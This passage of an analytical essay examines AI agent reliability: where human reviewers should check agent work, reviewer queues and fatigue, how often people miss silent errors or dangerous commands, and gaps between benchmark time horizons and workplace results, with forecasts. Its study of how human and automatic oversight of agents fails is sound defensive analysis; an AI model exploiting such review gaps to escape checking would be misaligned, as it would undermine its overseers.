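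*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) treats the choice as a route-finding problem. In the six-subtask project, each possible checkpoint would be a town, with a road between every two towns. Taking a road means doing all the work between those two checkpoints without a check. The road's length is the expected loss from errors on that stretch plus the cost of the review at the end, so the shortest route from start to finish gives the set of checks with the lowest total expected cost.

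If each review costs $4, it is cheapest to check once after planning and again just before integration. At $5 a review, only the check after planning is worthwhile. Above $7.50, it is cheapest to wait for the final check.

The factory models need care when applied to agents. Of the 58 papers, 49 cover a single line of stages and only four cover lines that merge in an assembly. In 32, the inspector never makes a mistake. Mandroli and colleagues also note that the models describe human and machine inspectors in the same way, with a few fixed numbers such as error rates. But a person's error rate can change with the number of items already checked, which makes extra checkpoints less useful than these models predict.

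### Where the losses are largest

#### Before work fans out

In the example, the plan is the best place for a check because 15 hours of later work depend on it. That advantage disappears if reviewers can't tell a bad plan from a good one. A reviewer who spots one wrong plan in five saves 0.15 agent hours on average, no more than a perfect check of a single module. Reviewers also can't find faults in parts of the plan that the agent hasn't worked out yet.

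The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied support checking early, because the faults typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 10 of the 95 runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one at the start, which anyone who knew the original request could have noticed. Other early faults were harder to see. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in each run, but Wang and colleagues found that in 37 of 88 runs the fault had entered before the marked step, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

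People seem to check plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an action. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds.

#### Before irreversible actions

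For an action that the agent can't undo, H can be far larger than the cost of the agent's time. Suppose an agent is about to email a price list to a thousand customers, with a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost $5,000. A reviewer who checks the email before the agent sends it and catches 80% of such mistakes saves $80 on average, which pays for 48 minutes of review.

Checks on irreversible actions need not be frequent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions and could see only part of each customer's system. If it is roughly right, an agent that asked a person about every irreversible action would interrupt them about once every 125 actions.

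#### Where no automatic check exists

If 5% of modules contain an error and a test catches 95% of those errors, only 0.25% of modules contain an error that the test missed. Human review of a tested module is then one-twentieth as useful, unless the missed errors are unusually serious. Reviewers can do more good by checking whether the program meets needs that no test covers.

#### At merge points

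A reviewer can inspect the three modules one by one or wait until all three are ready. A single review just before integration saves about 0.45 agent hours, the same as three separate reviews. With the single review, the reviewer studies the project only once and can see whether the modules fit together.

Waiting to review a module mainly adds clock time. Suppose module A takes three hours and is wrong, while the others take five. If the reviewer sees module A as soon as it is ready, the agent can rebuild it by hour six, and integration starts one hour late. If the reviewer waits until all three modules are finished, the new module A isn't ready until hour eight.

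A reviewer who waits until after integration can test the combined program, but if any module is wrong, the integration work is already wasted. A review at that point saves only about 0.2 agent hours, even counting errors in the integration itself. Long branches also need checks partway through. If each module were a chain of four one-hour subtasks, a mistake in the first hour would waste three more hours before the merge.

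### When the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

Checking the plan also saves clock time. A wrong plan adds 8.75 hours on average if it is found at the end, compared with one hour if a reviewer finds it at once. With a 5% chance of error, the expected saving is 0.05 × 7.75 hours, or about 23 minutes. A ten-minute review speeds up the project on average, provided the reviewer is free.

A reviewer who serves several agents often isn't. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and the time per review varies according to an exponential distribution. If the reviewer is busy a share ρ of the time, a new request finds ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of it on average, including the one under review. Each takes one average review time, so the average wait is:

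wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait, in review times | Average wait for a ten-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 190 minutes |

If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, checking the plan takes 100 minutes on average, including the wait and the review, but saves only 23 minutes. The check shortens the average project only if the reviewer is busy less than about 57% of the time.

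The wait also depends on how irregular the work is. If every review takes exactly ten minutes, the average wait when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time falls by half, to 45 minutes. The wait gets longer when requests come in bursts, such as when three modules finish together.

Now suppose the project requires a ten-minute review after every subtask. Every path from start to end goes through four reviews. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, those four reviews take 6 hours and 40 minutes on average, including waiting, and the project takes more than 15 hours instead of 8.75. If the agents became twice as fast, the reviews would take longer than the work. Faster agents would also ask for reviews more often, and the reviewer could take on only 11% more reviews.

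Adding agents causes the same problem. If each agent needs a ten-minute review for every hour it runs, one reviewer can keep up with at most six agents running continuously. The simple formula overstates the waits in a small team, because a waiting agent makes no new requests. But a seventh agent still can't increase the amount of reviewed work. *Long-running coding agents* (Hall, 2026) advises teams to run only as many code-writing agents at once as they can review and integrate. In *judgment is all you need*, an engineer reports losing track beyond about five projects at a time.

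Rabinowitz (1989) studied a single inspector, human or automatic, who serves several production stages. The manager must decide how many inspectors to have, which stages each one covers, and in what order they visit them. For agents, the order could depend on the network. A request from a subtask with a high criticality index should usually go first, because a delay there is most likely to hold up the whole project.

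#### Continuing while the review is pending

The agent doesn't always have to stop for approval. If three copies of the model start on the modules while the plan waits 100 minutes for approval, they do five hours of work. There is a 5% chance that the plan is wrong and the work is wasted, so the expected loss is 0.25 agent hours, or $2.50. That is a small price for avoiding the delay if the agent can discard the work, but an agent about to email a thousand customers should wait.

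### How often do reviewers miss errors?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice silent errors in an agent's code. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of tests in two, and passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

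Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will therefore learn little about whether the work is sound.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these figures don't show how much a slower review would help.

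Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which limits how much a second reviewer can help. If two people each had an independent 39% chance of finding the defect on every task, at least one would find it 63% of the time. On the hardest task, where each has an 8% chance, at least one would find it only about 15% of the time.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster reviews are still useful when several agents share a reviewer, because they shorten the queue.

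#### Tired reviewers

In a much larger test of how people handle permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

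Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. People may take more care with their own files. But the drop within a session suggests that adding requests makes each one less effective. If one request in a hundred is for a harmful action, the other ninety-nine take time and may also use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch it.

Approval habits also change over months. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

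That may be right, but interruptions don't directly measure careful supervision. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others happened because the user already had enough help. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

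Most of these studies put people in artificial situations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the same criticism of oversight research in general, which has only begun to examine how people supervise AI in their own work. The exact miss rates are therefore a poor guide to what an expert would miss on a familiar project, but it would still be unwise to assume that a reviewer catches nearly everything.

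### Can only people catch unexpected errors?

The software trainer Jason Gorman (2026), in *Out-Of-Distribution Checks*, argues that long agent tasks can't be reliable without people. Let C be the chance that a step is right and P the chance that an automatic check catches an error. The reliability of the step is then:

R = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − P)

Developers write checks for the errors they anticipate. Gorman thinks some errors will always be unanticipated, so P will always be below 1. By the product rule, an agent with a per-step reliability R of 99% can take ten steps before its overall reliability falls below 90%, but only one before it falls below 99%. Gorman concludes that people have to check the work often, because they can recognise when a problem is new.

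In a later post, *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) adds that reports of agents working reliably for days mostly come from people who haven't noticed the errors. One way to check is mutation testing, in which developers deliberately put faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. If the tests catch few of the faults, the program may well be broken even though it passes its tests.

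Gorman is right that software tests miss errors, but the formula also applies to checks by people. If a person examines every step and catches 39% of the errors that remain, the share found in the Python experiment, reliability still declines, but the agent can take 17 steps instead of ten before it falls below 90%.

People may also miss the errors that an automatic check misses. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check caught.

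People may be more useful checking an agent's results than its commands. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections began with the person catching someone else's error. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person often noticed results that made no physical or scientific sense. This supports a weaker version of Gorman's claim, that people catch some kinds of error that agents tend to overlook. However, the agents made most of the corrections, and the count leaves out errors that nobody found.

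A person also needs to catch each new kind of error only once if they then write a test for it. Mandroli and colleagues similarly distinguish between removing bad products in factories and finding what causes them. In Gorman's formula, each new test raises P for all later steps. P may never reach 1, but it came close enough in the Fermat project.

#### Evidence on intervention

Gorman cites research for the claim that reliability tends to stabilise when people take part in long agent tasks. The paper he links to, *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), instead tested a model trained on records of people guiding an agent. Two people guided the agent through 18 AI research tasks, such as designing a training method or cleaning a data set, and stepped in when it went off course. The researchers then used the recorded runs to train another model, GLM-4.5, and tested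 it on 20 other tasks.

| Model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 without the extra training | 11.85 |
| Trained on runs without human guidance | 12.66 |
| Trained on runs with human guidance | 21.86 |

The model trained on guided runs also kept improving its results for up to 16 hours, while the original model stopped improving after about four. The trained model took the tests without human help, so the experiment shows that guided runs make better training examples, but not how much a person would improve a run by intervening.

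Between August and December 2025, the success rate of Anthropic's coding agent on the most challenging tasks set by the company's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the product improved over the same period, so the agent probably needed less help. The figures therefore don't show that intervening less improves results. To measure the effect of intervention, researchers would have to give the same agent the same long tasks with and without a reviewer, and include the reviewer's time in the comparison.

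### Fixed checkpoints or reviews on request?

A project manager can set checkpoints in advance or let the agent ask for help when it is unsure. Suppose an agent does 100 subtasks and gets five wrong, and a reviewer has time to check ten. Ten picked at random will include half an error on average. If the agent picks the ten it is least sure about, and these include 40% of the errors, the reviewer sees two. Even a careful reviewer will miss the other three, because the agent was sure about that work and didn't pick it for review.

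Anthropic found that its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But most of its stops weren't to warn of a possible mistake. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops were to request passwords or other access.

The 95 failed runs studied by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how many failures such requests would miss. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, and in another 14 an agent expressed doubt but nobody acted on it. Calling in a reviewer at each of these signals would have covered at most 43 runs, or 45%, because the other 52 gave no warning. Since the sample leaves out successful runs, it can't show how often the same signals would have led to an unnecessary review.

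Some triggers for a check don't rely on the agent's judgement. Hall sets limits on running time, the number of files changed and the number of failed approaches, and inspects the work when an agent exceeds one of them. Exceeding a limit doesn't always mean something is wrong. An agent may spend twenty minutes on a slow test that it should be running, but if it has spent that time switching between two incompatible designs, it probably needs help.

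*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that people should supervise agents while they work, because reviews of finished output can't reliably catch their errors. But constant supervision would use up most of the time that agents are supposed to save. Fu and colleagues compromised in their guided runs by varying how often their two reviewers checked on the agent. The reviewers might look every ten minutes while the agent was writing a training program, but only every six hours while the program ran. The agent kept working when they weren't watching, including while they slept, and received their messages between steps.

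A sensible default is to always check the plan and irreversible actions, and to check other work when a warning or limit triggers a review. The reviewer should also inspect a small random sample of the work that triggered nothing. If 2% of that sample is wrong, the 500 unflagged subtasks in a project probably contain about ten errors.

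## Do benchmark time horizons hold in everyday work?

METR designs its benchmark tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that they are fair to both agents and human testers and a program can score the results. At work, instructions are often incomplete, other people's projects depend on the result, and a person decides whether it is good enough.

Suppose the customer for the six-subtask project has an old billing system that reads only one file format, and a single colleague knows this. An agent can build all three modules as planned, pass every test and still deliver a program the customer can't use.

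METR's human testers don't have this kind of inside knowledge either. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so an eight-hour task is one that takes a newcomer eight hours. An employee who knows the project might need only two or three.

### Messier tasks and stricter judges

In the March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, those less like a clean, fully specified test. In an August 2025 follow-up, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR cites both results as reasons an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate people's jobs.

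Those results come from older models, but newer ones also struggle with tasks that require judgement. In METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is unclear or slow to confirm.

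The SWE-CoWork benchmark tests how well agents work when they have to find out the requirements themselves. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*, describes its 101 programming assignments in a simulated software company. In each assignment, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether their changes worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

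The product rule could account for most of that difference. If an assignment has five independent requirements and an agent has a 63% chance of meeting each one, it has a 10% chance of meeting all five. With six requirements, the chance falls to 6%. The rule doesn't explain why the agents failed 37% of the tests, but the scattered requirements are a likely cause. To measure their effect, researchers would have to give the same agents the same assignments with every requirement written down.

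Some problems also build up without causing a test to fail. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code and finds that quality problems, measured as verbosity and structural deterioration, accumulate. Code that passes its tests can still be hard to change later, so an employer may reject work that would pass a benchmark.

### OpenAI's records of delegated research

Some of the most detailed figures on agents in everyday work come from two reports by OpenAI about its own researchers, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

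For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether researchers' tasks had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

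The November report counted tasks that agents completed without any intervention. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so these figures can't be combined exactly with those from September.

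The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, while the 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day excludes every task in which a person stepped in, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

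Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the September success rates in either direction. If 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and 60% of the other 70 succeed, the reported rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

#### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement. Success rates varied widely by task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models.

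If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the average success rate would be 52%. If four-fifths were monitoring tasks, it would be 68%, even though the agents were no better at either kind. OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for monitoring had increased notably between January and August, so such a shift may explain some of the rise. However, OpenAI measured that use in tokens, which don't show how many tasks of each length researchers delegated.

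The bias can also go the other way. As agents improve, people may trust them with harder tasks, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that users of Codex, the company's coding agent, moved to longer and harder tasks as the agent became better at working independently. Sorting tasks by how long they take a person corrects for greater length, but not for vaguer goals or less familiar code.

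Researchers may also have changed how often they intervene. If someone interrupts an agent that would have succeeded anyway, the success counts as assisted. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher watching four agents has less time to interrupt any one of them, which could raise the rate of unassisted success.

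### What half-life do these figures imply?

For illustration, we can treat tasks in the two-to-four-hour group as three-hour tasks and those in the four-to-eight-hour group as six-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, a 46% success rate at three hours implies a half-life of 3 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.46, or about 2.7 hours.

| Month | Assumed human time | Success without intervention | Implied half-life |
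|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3 hours | 23% | 1.4 hours |
| March | 6 hours | 13% | 2.0 hours |
| October | 3 hours | 46% | 2.7 hours |
| October | 6 hours | 35% | 4.0 hours |

The longer tasks give a longer half-life than the shorter ones in the same month, whereas a constant hazard rate would give the same half-life for both. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the October rate on three-hour tasks predicts 21% success on six-hour tasks, well below the actual 35%. METR's data show the same pattern, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain it here too. Another possible explanation is that researchers delegate a long task only when they expect it to go well.

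OpenAI's 2.7-hour figure is not directly comparable to a METR horizon. METR gives every agent the same set of tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose their own. Most of METR's task lengths come from timing people new to the work, while OpenAI's are estimates. OpenAI also counts a task as a failure to finish alone if the agent received one helpful comment, even if it would have recovered without it.

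### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam nevertheless argues that the gap is too large to dismiss. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, into the METR horizon it implies. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

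Those ratios compare each company's results with its own models. Naam also compares the results with the most capable models of any company on 1 September. Those models' ECI scores imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These two multiples imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

#### Do the companies' reports support the ratios?

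OpenAI's published success rates are compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes only if success declines very gradually as tasks get longer. This table extends three curves from the October figures to shorter tasks.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, from three-hour tasks only | 2.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| Logistic, from both groups | 2.4 hours | 17 minutes |
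| Weibull, from both groups | 2.3 hours | 10 minutes |

The three curves nearly agree at 50% but differ by a factor of five at 80%. Naam uses 80%, so the result depends heavily on how often agents fail at short tasks.

The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, but at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, it is 4.5 to 6.8 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's internal figure rather than 133 times. At 50% success, the gap is about tenfold.

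Google's own conclusions agree with the direction of Naam's argument. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the research are becoming automated but people remain involved. These findings are about the research process as a whole, so they can't confirm that the benchmark horizon is 41 times too long.

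Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The implied half-lives at OpenAI almost doubled in the seven months from March to October, while METR's benchmark horizons doubled about every four months. This difference supports Naam's claim, although changes in delegation could have made OpenAI's progress look faster or slower than it was.

#### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. An agent's METR horizon is itself an estimate, and predicting it from another index adds another source of error. This seems to matter, since comparing with METR's November figure removes most of the 133-fold gap. But a gap of more than twenty times remains, so the choice of index can't be the whole explanation.

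Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the difference between the internal data and the best models of any company, but not the 33-fold gap, because Naam gets that figure by comparing OpenAI's results with the horizon predicted for OpenAI's own models.

Anthropic hasn't published figures that would settle whether benchmark time horizons hold in everyday work. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But according to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so an agent could lead a task without finishing it alone.

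The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a program twice as fast when no such speedup exists, or to find a bug that isn't there. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent with 46% success on three-hour tasks would be completing 54% of the possible ones. Under a constant hazard, that implies a half-life of 3.4 hours on possible tasks. The agent's 80% horizon would be 65 minutes on possible tasks but only 18 minutes on all tasks. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally less, from 3.4 hours to 2.6.

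This is the most serious of the three objections because it could explain much of the gap at 80% without any weakness in the agents. It would matter less to an employer, who still has to find out which tasks are impossible and may pay for the failed attempts.

### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds if its result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

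Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports that the model scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Agents score lower when whole projects are judged strictly, but their scores have still risen quickly.

The index leaves out some difficulties of office work. A freelancer usually receives a brief and the necessary files, and rarely has to reconcile the wishes of 26 colleagues. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did much better on these projects than on the SWE-CoWork assignments, where they completed fewer than 8%. Missing context may be one reason, but the two benchmarks also differ in the kind of work they involve and how they define success.

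### How much of the gap comes from compounding failures?

METR's horizons already include compounding failures, since agents fail more often on its longer tasks. If an agent does worse on a task at work than on a benchmark task that takes a human the same time, something other than length must make failure more likely per hour of work, such as missing context, more requirements, fewer chances to notice and repair mistakes, or a stricter judge.

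Compounding then magnifies that difference. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps in a row. If unclear instructions lower its accuracy to just under 97%, it has the same chance of completing only 21, or one thirty-third as many. A small loss of reliability per step could produce a gap as large as Naam's. Because compounding and missing context make each other worse, we can't divide the gap between them.

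OpenAI's figures suggest that many failures depend little on task length. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%. Success rates differed much more between monitoring training runs and writing code for running models. Impossible requests, unclear goals and missing skills could all cause an agent to fail at a short task almost as often as at a long one.

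Researchers could separate these causes by varying one condition at a time. They could give an agent the same task once with a short request and once with a complete brief, and have both a program and an experienced employee judge each result. To measure the effect of length, they would have to join similar subtasks into longer projects while keeping the instructions and the standard of judging the same. Records of everyday use can't isolate the effect of length, because people give agents different kinds of work as the tasks get longer.

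## What do compounding failures imply for forecasts of longer tasks?

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and reported that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would grow tenfold in a year, from three or four working days to about a month and a half of full-time work.

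Such growth is possible even though every extra hour of work is another chance to fail, as long as newer agents fail less often per hour. But compounding creates a long delay between when agents can do a type of task half the time and when people can rely on them to do it.

### How solid is the 27-hour figure?

METR needed longer tasks because its old ones were becoming too easy for the best agents. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to Cotra. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because a precise estimate requires many tasks that the agent usually fails, and METR still had too few.

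Newsroom America reports that the November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. The 27-hour figure doesn't cover the open-ended tasks.

Timing people on longer tasks also takes a lot of skilled labor. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's working time. The choice of analysis also affects estimates more at the top of the range. In its March note, METR reported that fixing one mistake in its curve-fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

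Joining horizons from different sets of tasks into one trend is risky. If the 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 70 hours by November, but the November figure was 27 hours. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for agents than old tasks of the same length.

Cotra's forecasts show how much this noise matters. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called that guess much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is close to the January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

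### How can horizons grow exponentially if failures compound?

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours has a hazard rate of ln 2 / h. For a 27-hour horizon that is 0.026 per hour, or one fatal error in every 39 hours of human time on average. For a 54-hour horizon it is 0.013 per hour, or one in every 78 hours. Each doubling of the horizon is therefore a halving of the error rate. If m is the number of months from now:

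hazard rate = (ln 2 / 27) × 2^(−m/3.6)

horizon = 27 × 2^(m/3.6)

Compounding and the exponential trend can both hold, because compounding describes how one agent does on tasks of different lengths, while the trend compares agents released at different times.

Under this model, each doubling of the horizon also replaces the success rate on any fixed task with its square root. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 167-hour task, about a month of full-time work, 1.4% of the time. The next three doublings would raise that to 12%, 34% and 59% within eleven months. Three more doublings would take just as long and raise it only to 94%. Agents can therefore go from almost always failing at a type of work to completing it more than half the time within a year, and then take much longer to become dependable.

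If the hazard rate falls with task length, as the Weibull fits suggest, doubling the horizon requires less improvement than it would under a constant hazard rate. With k = 0.6, the hazard rate at every task length has to fall by only about a third, instead of half. Each doubling is therefore easier to achieve but improves reliability less.

None of this explains why the error rate should keep halving. The product rule allows horizons to grow exponentially but doesn't predict that they will. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is purely an observation.

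### Why might error rates keep halving?

In one explanation, each task draws its subtasks at random from a large pool, and the agent can't yet do some fraction of that pool. Longer tasks have more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't do. The fraction it can't do is its hazard rate per subtask, so the horizon doubles whenever that fraction halves.

Training shrinks the fraction, because a model is less likely to fail at something it has practised many times. Suppose the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of relevant practice, D:

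hazard rate ∝ D^(−a)

AI companies have increased training data and practice roughly exponentially. If D grows exponentially, then under this formula the hazard rate falls exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially. Horizons are growing tenfold a year, so a is about 1 if practice is also growing tenfold a year.

Unlike a trend line on a chart, this relationship gives a forecast that can be proved wrong. If a stays at 1 and practice grows only fourfold a year, horizons should double every six months. If practice grows only 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which computer hardware improves, horizons should double about every 20 months.

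The explanation fits some of the evidence well. An agent that lacks a skill will fail every time it needs that skill, which would help explain why METR's repeated runs of a task so often have the same result. Progress should also be fastest where skills are easy to practise. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models in a setup that recent training hasn't focused on, though it had too little earlier data to be confident.

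Other evidence fits less well:

- Random draws from one pool would produce a constant hazard rate across tasks, but METR's data show a falling one. Hard subtasks must be concentrated in certain tasks.
- Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time in the spline study, although longer tasks in that range should contain more subtasks.
- A model with the same training does better when it has more time to reason. More practice can't explain that.
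- METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, at very different levels. Companies may have increased practice in those fields too, or some skills may carry over between fields.

The power law is also only a description, and the account doesn't explain why ten times the practice should leave a tenth of the errors. It is hard to say how much of a company's training data is relevant to a given task. The account also doesn't separate making fewer mistakes from repairing more of them, a distinction that matters a great deal for long tasks.

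### When could an agent complete a month's work?

To grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours, the horizon has to double 2.63 times, which takes about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table also gives dates for higher success rates on the same task, assuming the pace holds and the success curve keeps its shape.

| Success on a 167-hour task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
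|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 80% | March 2028 (6 months later) | June 2028 (10 months later) |
| 99% | July 2029 (22 months later) | September 2030 (37 months later) |

These dates are an illustration, not a prediction. They apply to public models and to well-specified tasks like METR's.

We can check the curves against measurements at 80% success. In earlier models, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a delay of seven to nine months. That falls between the values in the two columns. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have, though those two estimates aren't independent.

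The 99% dates are much less certain. Under a constant hazard rate, 99% success on a month-long task requires an average of no more than one fatal error in about 16,600 hours of human time, which is more than eight years of full-time work. Such a low rate would be extremely difficult to measure on tasks this long, so agents might reach 99% without anyone being able to confirm it.

#### How far could measurement errors move the dates?

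In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a robustness check that is relevant to these dates. It included the uncertainty in human task times in the estimates of the horizons and the doubling time. This made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time still changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves every date in the table by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the September 2027 date by one month and the September 2030 date by almost five.

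METR may have used stronger testers on harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Suppose that, relative to a typical professional, the testers on ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on one-hour tasks. An apparent rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 10 would then really be from 1 hour to 20, and the true doubling time would be about 2.8 months instead of 3.6.

A bigger uncertainty is whether benchmark tasks are the right starting point, given the gap Naam describes between benchmarks and everyday work. If we start instead from the 2.7-hour half-life implied by OpenAI's October figures and assume it keeps growing at its rate since March, agents would reach 50% success on a month-long task around the middle of 2030, almost three years later than on the benchmark trend.

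### Will the pace hold?

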